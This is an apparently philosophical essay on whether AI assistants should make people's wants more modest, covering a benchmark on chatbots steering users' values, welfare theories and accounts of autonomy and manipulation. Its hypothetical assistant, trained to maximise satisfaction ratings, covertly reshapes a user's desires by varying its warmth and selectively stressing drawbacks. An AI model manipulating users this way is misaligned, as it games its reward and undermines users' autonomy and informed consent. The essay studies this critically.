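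Chatbots also respond to values that users state outright. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests these responses with 500 AI-written messages from imaginary users with peculiar values, such as a strong attachment to palindromes. Each user faces a choice between the peculiar value and something conventional, such as more money. A chatbot scores well if it accepts the value and helps the user act on it, and badly if it steers them towards the conventional benefit.

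The average score across 25 models was 42 per cent. Meta's models averaged 56 per cent and xAI's 52 per cent, while Anthropic's averaged only 25 per cent, although they did best across the benchmark's six tests overall. Newer models have since replaced all 25, which date from 2025 or earlier. The test measures only what chatbots reply, not whether the replies change anyone's mind. Some replies that lose marks may also be good advice, since a friend would probably mention the money too.

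Even so, the direction of the steering matters. Someone who would rather have a quiet, badly paid job than a promotion has a modest want that many people find peculiar. A chatbot that nudges peculiar values towards conventional ones might talk them into the promotion. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar pull towards self-enhancement, with different methods and real people. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that chatbots might make people's wants less modest unless someone designed them not to.

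### Measuring a lasting want

These studies show that an open conversation can change opinions a good deal for a short time and a little for several months. They also show that a chatbot can alter someone's judgement of a particular act for at least two weeks, and their priorities while they make a decision. None of the studies tracked what people want for their own lives, so it is still unknown whether an AI system can give someone a more modest want that lasts.

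Wants can still change. People's values change over the years, and Stutzer's Swiss data suggest that living among richer neighbours raises the income people feel they need. These influences work through years of experience, which a ten-minute conversation can't imitate. A chatbot that someone consults every day for a decade might influence them more as a neighbour does than as a canvasser does, but no experiment has run long enough to find out.

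A study of how far wants can be changed would have to ask about wants, not opinions. Van Praag's question about what income a household would call sufficient is a good start, because naming a lower income is close to what "more modest" means. Researchers would need to ask it several times before the study began to learn how much the answer changes on its own. They would also need to track behavior, such as whether people turn down overtime or move somewhere smaller, since people can learn to give the answers a chatbot approves of.

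The study would have to distinguish a changed want from other things that look like one. Nadia might say she no longer wants a large house because she has learned what it costs to run, or because she has given up hope of affording one. Researchers could give another group the same facts in a leaflet. If the leaflet worked as well as the chatbot, the facts probably caused the change. To test for lost hope, they could ask people what they would choose if money were no obstacle, and look closely at those who got a large pay rise during the study. If those people wanted a large house again once they could afford it, they had never really stopped wanting one.

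The researchers would then have to take the chatbot away from some participants, perhaps after two years, and keep measuring everyone's wants. If wants grew again only among the people who lost the chatbot, it would have been holding their wants down without changing them permanently. Keeping wants modest would then require influencing people indefinitely, which is a very different proposal from changing them once.

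Such a study would also need a lot of people. A simple comparison needs about 15.7/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is about 390 for an effect of 0.2, but about 13,600 for one as small as the covert chatbot's effect on opinions about basic income. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce the number needed, but some extra people would have to be recruited to allow for dropouts over the years. The chatbot would probably be obsolete before the study ended, so researchers would have to decide at the start whether to keep the old model running or let participants move to newer ones, as they would in ordinary life.

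## Is a person better off when a changed want is satisfied?

If a chatbot or a government could permanently stop Nadia from wanting a large house, she would be easier to satisfy, but she might be no better off. Suppose a hypnotist makes her want a stamp album and then gives her one. Having the album is probably better for her now than going without it, but that doesn't mean she is better off than if the hypnotist had left her alone. Anyone who says that making people's wants modest is good for them has to compare their lives with the lives they would have led unchanged. Philosophers disagree about that comparison because they disagree about what makes a life go well.

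### Welfare as getting what one wants

A person's welfare is how well their life goes for them. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorts theories of welfare into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them.

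The proposal relies most on desire-fulfilment theories. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, hold a bold version, that morality is all about welfare and welfare is all about preferences, though they know some people consider this unsound and old-fashioned. If they are right, an AI system that satisfies all of someone's preferences has done everything it can for that person. Replacing Nadia's want for a large house with a want for a flat would then save resources without making her worse off. But if welfare depends on more than preferences, an AI system could satisfy everyone's preferences and still leave them with bad lives.

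Whichever theory of welfare is right, people with modest wants would have less to fight over and fewer reasons to gamble. These are reasons to change Nadia for the sake of other people or everyone's safety, but they don't show that the change is good for her.

Even Parfit's version of the preference theory leaves out many preferences. He imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that people think is fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. It would be odd to say that this made Parfit's life go better, so he considers a narrower theory that counts only desires about one's own life. On this theory, if someone wants not to be deceived, deceiving them is bad for them even if they never find out. A company couldn't benefit such a person by tricking them into thinking their wants were satisfied. It would have to remove their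 wish for the truth as well, and a preference theory needs some further principle to explain why that would be wrong.

### A craving that is always met

In his best-known objection to adding up satisfied desires, Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. This desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit gives you a lifetime's supply, so you always satisfy it at once. The injections bring no pleasure, and you spend the rest of each day as you did before.

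The craving is modest, because a small amount of one substance satisfies it, and simple, because a single sentence describes it completely. It would be hard to engineer a human desire that a crude AI system could satisfy more easily.

Parfit calls a theory summative if it adds up all of a person's desires, counting each satisfied desire as a plus and each frustrated one as a minus, weighted by strength. On such a theory, he does you a great favour by making you addicted to a drug that you can take every morning. You go on wishing you were not an addict, but satisfying a strong desire every morning easily outweighs that mild frustration. Parfit finds this conclusion implausible.

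A defender of summing could avoid this result by ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in great pain has a strong desire not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have that desire either. Ignoring it would imply that the pain isn't bad for them. The defender could instead count only desires for things that the person finds attractive, and say that the morning craving is a mere compulsion. This may exclude the craving for the drug, but a more skilful engineer could make the injections seem attractive too.

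Parfit prefers global theories, which count only a person's preferences about their life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. On these theories, the drug doesn't benefit you, because you would prefer a life without the addiction both before the first injection and afterwards. The theories don't count the morning cravings separately, because you already took them into account when you formed that preference.

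Parfit gives another example, closer to a modest life. You could have fifty years of great happiness, achievement and love, or a life of any length that is always barely worth living, with nothing bad in it and a few small pleasures each day. If we add up satisfied desires, the drab life is better once it is long enough. Parfit thinks the fifty years would be better, and that he would probably prefer them whichever life he led. This is an objection to adding up small satisfactions without limit, but it doesn't count against a modest life of normal length that the person living it prefers to the alternatives.

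### When a satisfied extra want adds nothing

Christoph Fehige, one of the editors of *Preferences*, avoids Parfit's conclusion about the drug in a different way. In his essay there, he imagines giving Kate a pill that makes her want a particular tree in Sydney to be red, and also painting the tree red. Her want is satisfied, but it is hard to see how this has done her any good. On Fehige's view, which he calls antifrustrationism, frustrated wants make a life worse, but an extra want that is satisfied adds nothing to it. The philosopher Peter Singer compares this to a ledger in which every new want is a debt, and satisfying the want only cancels the debt. This explains why the stamp album is good for Nadia after the hypnosis even though the hypnosis did her no good.

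Suppose a person has three wants, each of strength 5, and has satisfied two of them. The simple sum is 5 + 5 − 5 = 5. Fehige's count leaves out satisfied wants, so it is −5. Changing the person's wants affects the two totals differently.

| Change to the person's wants | Simple sum | Frustration count |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | −5 |
| Delete the unmet want | 10 | 0 |
| Replace the unmet want with a satisfied one of strength 5 | 15 | 0 |
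| Add a satisfied craving of strength 20 | 25 | −5 |
| Delete every want | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the unmet want improves both totals, so either method supports ridding people of hopeless ambitions. But the simple sum rises most when the person acquires a strong craving. An AI system that maximised this sum would give people intense desires for whatever was easiest to supply, and would have little reason to make their wants fewer or weaker.

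Fehige's count gives the system no reason to do that. But it gives a person with no wants the same score as a person whose every want is satisfied. A life without wants is therefore as good as any, and better than almost every life anyone has led. Fehige accepts that even a perfectly satisfied life is no better for someone than never having been born.

Depression makes this conclusion hard to accept. Tully, in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, discusses people so severely depressed that they seem to have no desires left. They have no frustrated wants, but their lives are going very badly. This is a problem for desire theories in general, because the simple sum for such a person is also zero, the score for a life that is neither good nor bad. Anyone trying to reduce people's wants therefore needs a way to distinguish contentment from apathy that doesn't just count frustrated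 desires.

The best argument for views like Fehige's is that happiness may not make up for the worst suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which defends views on which only the absence of bad things makes a life better, asks whether enough happy moments could always offset agony, even within one life. Someone who thinks they couldn't has a reason to care more about preventing frustration than about creating satisfaction. But that reason is strongest for agony, and an unmet want for a large house is usually milder.

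Handfield (2011), in *Absent Desires*, takes a position between the simple sum and Fehige's count. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied desire and not having the desire at all are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equally good either. On this view, we can't say that the craving of strength 20 benefits the person, but we also don't have to say that an empty life is just as good as a full one. Someone who replaced Nadia's ambition with a few easily satisfied wants, and satisfied them, could still claim to have removed a frustration, but couldn't claim that the new wants were a further benefit.

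### Contentment among people who have little

Many people want little because they have never been able to have much. An adaptive preference is one that someone forms by shrinking their wants to fit their options. The philosopher Jon Elster's classic example is the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

The economist Amartya Sen argues in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that people in lasting poverty or under someone else's control often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so measuring their welfare by how satisfied they are underestimates how badly off they are. Elsewhere he discusses a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen thought the widows had come to expect so little that they no longer described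 their condition as bad. The survey asked about health, not wants, and some widows may have been unwilling to complain, so it is better evidence that people's reports can hide deprivation than that their wants had shrunk.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Men at the kiln earned more, and only they could move up to skilled jobs. Jayamma didn't protest, because she saw this as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure a list of basic capabilities for everyone, including good health, education and some control over one's surroundings, even for people who don't ask for them. People remain free not to use a capability, just as someone with plenty of food can choose to fast.

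Sen and Nussbaum give strong reasons not to make people's wants modest as a substitute for giving them what they need. Their objection has less force if AI has already made everyone healthy, educated and secure. Nadia isn't deprived if she lives in a decent flat, sees a doctor when she is ill and could train for another job. But anyone who defends modest wants this way is no longer measuring welfare by preferences alone, because the defence relies on Nadia's housing, medical care and opportunities rather than on her contentment.

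Other philosophers think people dismiss adapted preferences too easily. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader argues that people who accept deprivation often haven't lost their judgement. A woman who gives her husband the best food may know that she is hungry but think that keeping his goodwill is worth it. This can be a reasonable choice among bad options. Khader is more concerned about preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing and that people formed in bad conditions and would probably give up in better ones. She wants aid workers to identify such preferences together with the people who hold them.

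Some disabled people say that they are happy and wouldn't choose to be non-disabled. Critics often treat such statements as a sign that these people have adapted to misfortune. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes replies that this reasoning is circular because it assumes that disability is a misfortune. We could use the same reasoning to dismiss gay people who are glad to be gay in a society that makes their lives difficult.

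So a modest want isn't suspect just because the person has few options, and satisfying it may do them a lot of good. Khader's condition about better circumstances can also serve as a test. A quiet life among friends would probably pass, since many people with money and freedom choose one, but Jayamma's acceptance of lower pay might not. However, Khader and Barnes defend preferences that people formed while living their own lives, and their arguments don't justify creating such preferences in others. If we should take contented people at their word, we should also believe Nadia when she says she wants a large house.

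### Socrates and the fool

Even people who are healthy, free and content may be missing something. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observes that a creature with a low capacity for enjoyment has the best chance of being fully satisfied, while a more gifted one will always find its happiness imperfect. He still thinks it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". His evidence is that people who know both higher and lower pleasures prefer a life that uses their higher abilities, even if it brings more discontent.

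Nadia's approval of the change would tell us little if the change had damaged her ability to care about difficult things, even though she would have experienced both ambition and contentment. Mill warns that people easily lose the capacity for nobler feelings if they don't use it. He thinks that those who give up higher pleasures for lower ones have usually already lost the ability to enjoy the higher ones.

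Mill was a hedonist who thought some pleasures were better in quality than others. Stricter hedonists object that if one pleasure is better than another that feels just as good, something besides pleasure must matter. Jeremy Bentham, who taught the young Mill, thought the children's game of push-pin was as valuable as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. A stricter hedonist can explain much of our admiration for Socrates by pointing out that his abilities would bring him further pleasures later and that his conversation benefited other people. If the fool would still enjoy life more once those later pleasures are counted, the hedonist concludes that the fool's life is better for the person living it. Our reluctance to change places with the fool may only show that we now want things the fool doesn't.

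Parfit describes another kind of hedonism, on which one experience is better than another if the person prefers it. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being euphoric but confused. On this view, his painful clarity was the better state of mind for him. The same reasoning would apply to a dissatisfied Socrates who wouldn't give up thinking. But these conclusions depend on what Freud and Socrates preferred, so if someone had first made Freud prefer the euphoria, the drugs would have been better for him.

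Mill's comparison of a dissatisfied Socrates with a satisfied fool is a better argument against reducing people's abilities than against making their wants more modest. Socrates was famous for owning little and often going barefoot. He wanted knowledge, which is hard to get but needn't use up much land or money. A programme that reduced only people's desire for possessions and left their curiosity intact could produce people rather like him, who might still be dissatisfied.

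### Whose verdict counts?

Parfit's addict regrets the addiction throughout, but thorough preference engineering would change what people think of their whole lives. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* imagines a pill that would make a happy person abandon their most important goals, their career and the people they love, but raise their lifetime well-being. It argues that taking the pill could still be worse for someone who would prefer not to. However, that person might be glad afterwards that they took it.

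The philosopher Dale Dorsey (2019) discusses a similar pill, adapting an example from Richard Arneson. An athlete could pursue his dream of Olympic-quality achievements with mixed success, or take a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he could easily manage. Dorsey grants that the pill would give him a higher welfare score. But he thinks the athlete's own interests give him no reason to take it, because those reasons depend on the wants he has independently of taking the pill. This fits most people's reaction, but it is odd to say that someone's own interests give them no reason to do what would be better for them. If losing his dream would be a tragedy for the athlete, it seems simpler to say the pill would make him worse off.

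Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues instead that each possible version of a person should judge only the life that version would lead. Suppose Nadia's parents could have raised her to want a large house or to be happy with a flat, and she would have lived in the same flat either way. In the table, positive numbers mean that she is in favour of a life as a whole, and negative numbers mean that she is against it.

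| | Her view of the ambitious life | Her view of the modest life |
|---|---|---|
| If her parents raise her to be ambitious | −4 | −8 |
| If her parents raise her to be modest | 1 | 6 |

Bykvist would compare the −4 that ambitious Nadia gives her own life with the 6 that modest Nadia gives hers, and conclude that the modest upbringing is better for her. Ambitious Nadia's low opinion of the modest life makes no difference, because she would never have led it. Parfit says something similar about choosing between a party and an evening reading *King Lear*. If he would be glad of either choice, but much gladder of *King Lear*, then reading it gives him a better evening.

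This is one of the most favourable results for modest wants, but Bykvist's rule can also favour a change that a person would oppose in either life. In one of his examples, a woman leading the first of two possible lives would score it at 0, which is neutral, and the second at −2. If she led the second, she would score it at 6 and the first at 8. She would prefer the first life whichever one she led, yet Bykvist counts the second as better for her, because he compares the scores she would give each life while leading it, and 6 is more than 0. Real-time reward, the objective that adds up a user's scores at each moment, had the same problem.

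Bykvist assumes that the attitudes he compares are already rational, autonomous and authentic. If attitudes must have these qualities to count, an engineered want might not count, depending on how the engineers produced it. He also assumes that a person keeps the same attitudes throughout each possible life, and says that his theory doesn't settle conflicts over time or the creation of new desires. His theory therefore applies more directly to how Nadia's parents might have raised her than to changing her at forty, when she has already been ambitious for decades.

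In later work, Bykvist extended the idea to different times in one life, so that a person's well-being in each period depends only on their attitude to that period at the time. Moreno (2025) disagrees in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, using an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Someone has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age. When young, they score the adventurous period at 10 and the quiet one at −5. When old, they score the adventurous period at −3 and the quiet one at 7. Bykvist would score their well-being at 10 in youth and 7 in old age. Moreno thinks their well-being at each age also depends on how they feel then about the other period, which gives 10 − 5 = 5 in youth and 7 − 3 = 4 in old age.

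Moreno explains the appeal of Bykvist's view by distinguishing two things we might mean by an attitude to the future. A young person who loves grapes may know that they will dislike grapes later. They probably only want some now and don't care whether they have any at eighty. In that case the older self's taste should decide. But if a young person does mind what will happen to them at eighty, Moreno thinks that this affects how well off they are now. The same distinction applies to Nadia, who may only mean that she wouldn't enjoy a small flat today, or may hate the idea of ever becoming someone who would settle for one.

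*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) is about how people should choose when their values may change. In one example, Aneri can work as a conservation officer, which suits her present values, or as a police officer, which she would now find frustrating. But police work would probably make her value conformity more, and the job would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

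Pettigrew's solution is to use a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose that Aneri's present values score conservation work at 10 and police work at 2, and that as a police officer she would score police work at 11. If we leave out her past and give her present values a weight of λ, the average score for police work is

2λ + 11(1 − λ) = 11 − 9λ

If Aneri chooses conservation, her values stay the same, so that job scores 10 whatever the weight (λ) on her present values. Police work wins by 11 to 10 if the comparison counts only how well each job would suit the person doing it. But conservation scores higher once λ exceeds one ninth, so even a modest weight on her present values reverses the result.

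On this approach, satisfying an engineered want doesn't automatically justify creating it, because the person's earlier values still count. But a large enough improvement by the later self's standards could outweigh those values. The result depends heavily on how much weight each self's values get, and much of Pettigrew's book is about how to set these weights. The book deals with people choosing for themselves, however. If someone else decided to change Aneri, they would have to choose the weights for her, and could easily pick ones that suited their plans.

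### What each theory implies for modest wants

The proposal does better on some theories of welfare than on others, and for different reasons.

| Theory of welfare | When more modest wants benefit someone |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | When the person enjoys life more as a result |
| Summed desires | When satisfaction minus frustration goes up |
| Global preferences | When the person prefers the changed life as a whole, by whichever self's preferences count |
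| Antifrustrationism | When less of what the person wants goes unmet |
| Objective list | When the person gains more of what is good for people than they lose |

Hedonists should find the proposal attractive if wanting less makes people happier, and Stutzer's Swiss data are limited evidence that it does. But hedonists value modest wants only as a means to happiness. If a harmless drug made Nadia just as happy without changing what she wanted, they would consider it equally good for her.

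Antifrustrationism most directly supports making wants more modest, since it counts any unmet want against a life and modest wants are less likely to go unmet. But it supports removing wants altogether just as strongly. Measuring well-being by adding up desires also supports replacing an unmet want with a satisfied one, but it would favour strong cravings over a quiet life whenever the cravings were easy to satisfy.

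An objective list may be the account of welfare least favorable to modest wants, because it doesn't let people improve their lives just by lowering their standards. Parfit mentions John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, although he could make great progress in applied mathematics. Counting grass could be best for him if his welfare depends only on informed preferences about his own life, but few objective lists would include it. Parfit also suggests that being manipulated or deceived may be bad for people, so the way someone lowered Nadia's ambitions could itself make her life worse.

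But the grass counter's problem is what he wants, not that it costs little. Many of the good things on such lists also cost little. Parfit's examples include knowledge, being a good parent, developing one's abilities and appreciating beauty, and other lists add friendship. Someone who gave up wanting a mansion and spent the extra time on these things could be much better off.

Parfit also suggests combining the theories, so that what is best for someone is to have good things and to want or enjoy them. On this view, a change in what people want can benefit them even if nothing else in their lives changes. Suppose Nadia has a sister nearby, an interesting job and a flat with room for friends, but hardly values any of them because she is always thinking about a bigger house. If she came to want the life she has, she would gain something that neither those good things nor contentment could give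 her alone. If she had no friends and a dull job, the same contentment would do her much less good.

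## When does changing what someone wants wrong them?

Even if losing her wish for a large house made Nadia better off, she might still have a complaint about how it happened. A friend who secretly reads your diary and uses it to steer you into a job you come to love has done you a favour but also wronged you.

Imagine that Nadia has talked every day for three years to an AI assistant trained with rewards for keeping her satisfied. It couldn't get her the large house she wanted, but it learned by trial and error that she gave better ratings when she wasn't thinking about houses. It responded more warmly when she spoke fondly of her flat. When she brought up houses, it made accurate points about damp, mortgages and long commutes, then changed the subject. Nobody at the company planned this, and Nadia hasn't noticed. She no longer wants a large house, can give sensible reasons for that, and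 enjoys her life more than she used to.

Whether anyone has wronged her depends partly on what makes a want a person's own, and philosophers have given very different answers.

### Sour grapes and character planning

*Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) contrasts the fox who called the grapes sour, and who never decided to stop wanting them, with people who deliberately reshape their wants to suit what they see is possible for them. Elster calls this deliberate change character planning. Richard Holton's preface to a later edition gives Stoics and Buddhists as examples. They want their wants to fit the world, so it seems perfectly rational for them to change those wants. The fox has no such aim, and a blind mechanism changes his wants without his knowledge.

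This contrast affects what a person's contentment can justify. In his chapter on sour grapes, Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if those wants have already adjusted to what was available. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion is no reason to keep them from him. In the same way, the company can't defend its assistant just by pointing out that Nadia no longer wants a house.

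Elster also says that, typically, people with sour grapes give up more than they need to and run down what they can't have, while character planners can stop at the right point and learn to think better of what is within reach. Nadia's assistant did some of both, since it talked down houses and encouraged her fondness for the flat, but she didn't plan any of it.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that sour grapes are bad for autonomy but thinks Elster never explains why. Elster treats desires as autonomous if they weren't produced by faulty mechanisms, which doesn't help us decide which mechanisms are faulty. The fault can't just be that the process is unconscious, because the desires to eat and sleep usually arise unconsciously too, and they can still be autonomous.

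Deliberately changing one's own desires isn't always harmless either. The philosopher David Zimmerman worries about people with very few options who set out to get rid of whatever desires make them unhappy. Such plans can also fail. Elster came to think he had been too enthusiastic about people choosing their own characters, because people can't reach some states of mind by aiming at them. Most insomniacs who try hard to fall asleep, for example, make it worse. Contentment may be partly like this, since someone who checks every evening whether she is content yet probably isn't. So a person who sincerely wants to want less may have good reason to ask for help.

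### Endorsing the want

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that people have free will when the desires that move them are the ones they want to be moved by. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to be moved by the craving. This second want is a second-order preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to have. Nadia has no such conflict. She likes being someone who is happy in a flat, so on Frankfurt's test her new want is her own.

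Frankfurt later put more weight on whether people are satisfied with their motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he understood this satisfaction as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". This change makes the test even easier for Nadia to pass, because an assistant that is good at making people content will tend to remove those feelings.

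Marilyn Friedman's counterexample is a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she has a strong second-order preference not to have such disobedient wants. If autonomy means following one's second-order preferences, she is autonomous when she suppresses her reluctance and washes up. Friedman thinks she might be more autonomous if she left the dishes and questioned her wish to be obedient. Colburn adds that this wish might be a case of sour grapes, a response to a society that offers independent women very little.

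The weakness of endorsement tests is that they cover only how a person's attitudes fit together now. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out, even an addict who doesn't object to the addiction is self-governing under the strictest versions. Endorsement is still worth checking, because Nadia hating her new indifference to houses would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong, though her liking it is much weaker evidence that nothing has.

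### Where the want came from

Alfred Mele describes an academic named Beth whose dean wishes she worked harder. In Gorin's (2014) retelling in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, the dean hires psychologists who find out what motivates her, then brainwash her, giving her the outlook of a highly productive scholar and removing whatever values had held her back. In Mele's original version, Beth ends up with the same values as Ann, a colleague who developed hers without interference. Both women now endorse their work equally, so a test based only on the present can't distinguish them. If Ann governs herself and Beth doesn't, the difference must lie in their histories.

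John Christman proposed a test of this kind. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out its three conditions for a desire to be autonomous:

1. The person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance.
3. The person's self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

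Suppose someone had shown Nadia how the assistant was responding to her. In the first month she would probably have been angry and stopped using it, but by the third year she might have laughed. Christman asks whether the person would resist how the want developed, so her early anger should count against the assistant. But the want developed through hundreds of small exchanges, and she might have objected to the whole process without minding any single step. The test doesn't specify which of these two reactions matters.

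This historical test can also disqualify wants that seem genuine. A man whose friends dragged him to choir practice despite his complaints may love singing ten years later. He resisted the desire as it grew, but few people would say it isn't his. *Autonomy and History* argues more generally that historical tests demand too much, because many autonomous desires lack the origins these tests require.

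### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. He thinks covert influence undermines it, where an influence is covert if it explains a person's commitment only while it stays hidden from them. His example, borrowed from Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People leave their seats sincerely wanting ice cream. Those who learn about the advertisements may still want it, but they will either have found their own reasons or see the desire as an unwelcome craving. In both cases, the advertisements no longer explain a sincere preference.

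This gives a reason to object to sour grapes that doesn't apply to hunger. The fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are out of reach. In character planning, a person deliberately shapes their own wants, so they can keep those wants while knowing where they came from.

Someone could try Colburn's test on Nadia by telling her everything. If she says the points about damp and commuting were good and stays happy in her flat, at least part of the explanation never needed to be hidden. If she stops liking the flat when she learns that the assistant had been rewarding her for praising it, the influence was covert. The test may therefore separate the part of her contentment that is her own from the part that isn't.

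But an influence can be covert and harmless. A man may like a new colleague because her laugh resembles his late aunt's, and the effect may depend on his not noticing the resemblance. That doesn't seem to make the friendship defective. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn never shows that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. Open influence can also be wrong, as when an assistant nags its user every morning until she gives in.

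Colburn discusses a case close to the proposal. Someone who has failed at open character planning might let an expert change their preferences covertly. The methods are hidden, but the decision to use them isn't, and he counts this as character planning. If he is right, a company could use methods on a willing customer without wronging them, even though the same methods would wrong Nadia.

### Going around a person's judgement

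People often say that manipulation bypasses reason. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising would bypass it completely if they worked as well as people imagine. Nadia's assistant doesn't bypass her reason, because she hears what it says about damp and thinks it over.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several accounts that cover milder cases. One treats manipulation as trickery, which leads people into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, undeserved guilt, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. Nadia's beliefs are true, but the assistant has made the drawbacks of houses unusually prominent to her, so it may have tricked her in this sense. But many accounts also require a manipulator who intends the fault or recognises it as one, and nobody at the company intended or recognised any fault.

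Michael Klenk criticises the trickery account in *Interpersonal Manipulation* and has proposed another that fits Nadia's case better. He thinks manipulators are careless because they influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reasons to those people. The assistant's training strengthened whatever pleased Nadia, whether or not it gave her a reason to prefer her flat. The company that chose this training method could certainly be careless, even if it may be odd to call software careless.

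Manipulation is hard to define as bypassing or damaging reason, because a manipulator can use nothing but good arguments. In one of Gorin's examples, Jacques believes that only God's existence gives him a reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments against God's existence, expecting Jacques to kill himself, which he does. Jacques reasons carefully throughout, yet James has plainly manipulated him. Some influences, such as dressing smartly for an interview, also don't work through reasons but seem innocent. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, partly because people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease.

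Benefiting someone doesn't settle whether manipulating them wrongs them. The encyclopedia gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving, who manipulates her into staying away. He probably does the right thing overall, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help her. Irving can at least say that Tonya was in danger and had already decided to leave. Neither was true of Nadia, and the company could easily have told her what its assistant was doing.

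### What the person would have allowed

We could ask people how they are willing to be influenced instead of looking for one rule that covers everyone. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish a preference about what one's preferences should be from a preference about how they should form, which they call a preference-change preference. Nadia might be glad to want less but still object to being flattered into it. She might tell a new assistant to argue with her freely and show her figures, but never to vary its warmth to suit its own ends.

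This is the easiest of the tests to apply, since a company can ask its users before it begins. It also allows for differences between people. Philosophers often treat calm, well-informed reflection as the best guide to what someone really wants, but Franklin and colleagues note that some people think their true preferences emerge at more emotional moments. Someone like that might welcome influences that Nadia would reject.

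However, preferences about how to change are as open to influence as any others. A cult member may sincerely want the cult's leader to decide what she wants, but that doesn't make the leader's influence acceptable. Some people also ask for more protection than anyone owes them. A bigot may want nobody to challenge his opinion of his neighbours, but a neighbour who politely does so hasn't wronged him. Franklin and colleagues accept that a weak second-order preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one, and something similar probably applies to preferences about how to change. Many people have never thought about how they want to change, and their answers may depend on how the company words the question.

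### Consent before and after

The obvious remedy is to ask Nadia for permission. Russell's puzzle about Harriet, who prefers A to B, suggests that Nadia should refuse, because after the change she would choose something she doesn't want now. She might still agree, for at least two reasons.

A second-order preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences, can give someone a reason to accept a change in what they want. Nadia may want a large house and also wish she were less like her father, who never enjoyed anything he owned. If she cares more about not turning into him than about the house, she has a reason to accept a change in her preferences, even though she still prefers houses to flats.

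The other is frustration that she has no better way to relieve. Suppose she scores life in a large house at 10 and life in her flat at 4, but takes off 3 points if she would spend it longing for a house. If she keeps the want and has a probability p of getting the house, her expected score is

10p + (4 − 3)(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

If Nadia stops wanting a house, she stays in the flat without the longing and scores 4. Giving up the want is therefore better if p is less than one third. Nadia assigns all these scores while she still wants a house, so she can agree without adopting her future self's standards. Harriet's choice looks irrational only if A is still available to her.

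But this also means that anyone who can lower p can get Nadia to agree. An assistant could make her chances look hopeless by never mentioning affordable houses, then offer to cure her disappointment. Her consent is worth much more if whoever offers the cure didn't cause her frustration and couldn't easily have relieved it another way. Manipulation is also widely thought to invalidate consent, so the assistant can't use its warmth to get her consent to being influenced by that warmth.

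Even when consent is honest, the person giving it must choose which values to use, as Aneri had to. Pettigrew's *Choosing for changing selves I* raises the same question about deciding whether to become a parent. Nadia can consent to the process without knowing how she will feel about houses afterwards.

If the process takes years, Nadia should also be able to change her mind. After two years, though, the assistant will have partly shaped the person deciding whether to stop. She could partly address this at the start by setting an end date, planning months without the assistant, and naming a friend who can read the transcripts.

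Approval given only after the change is weaker still. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* asks whether the assistant that reconciled Alice to fast food was aligned if the outcome would have horrified her at the start. Her later approval can't settle this, because an assistant that changes people thoroughly enough will always get their approval, even if it manipulated them.

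Later approval still deserves some weight, as when a man sincerely thanks the friends who badgered him into giving up drink. Nadia's approval would be better evidence if she gave it after reading the transcripts and spending some months without the assistant. It would also help to ask what she thinks of the method, not just whether she is happy with the result.

### Being able to change course

Nora Ammann's account of legitimate value change combines several of these ideas. Like *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, her essay series *The Value Change Problem* argues that AI systems can do wrong by blocking legitimate changes of value as well as by causing illegitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate in her sense depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new values are good. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures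 of institutions.

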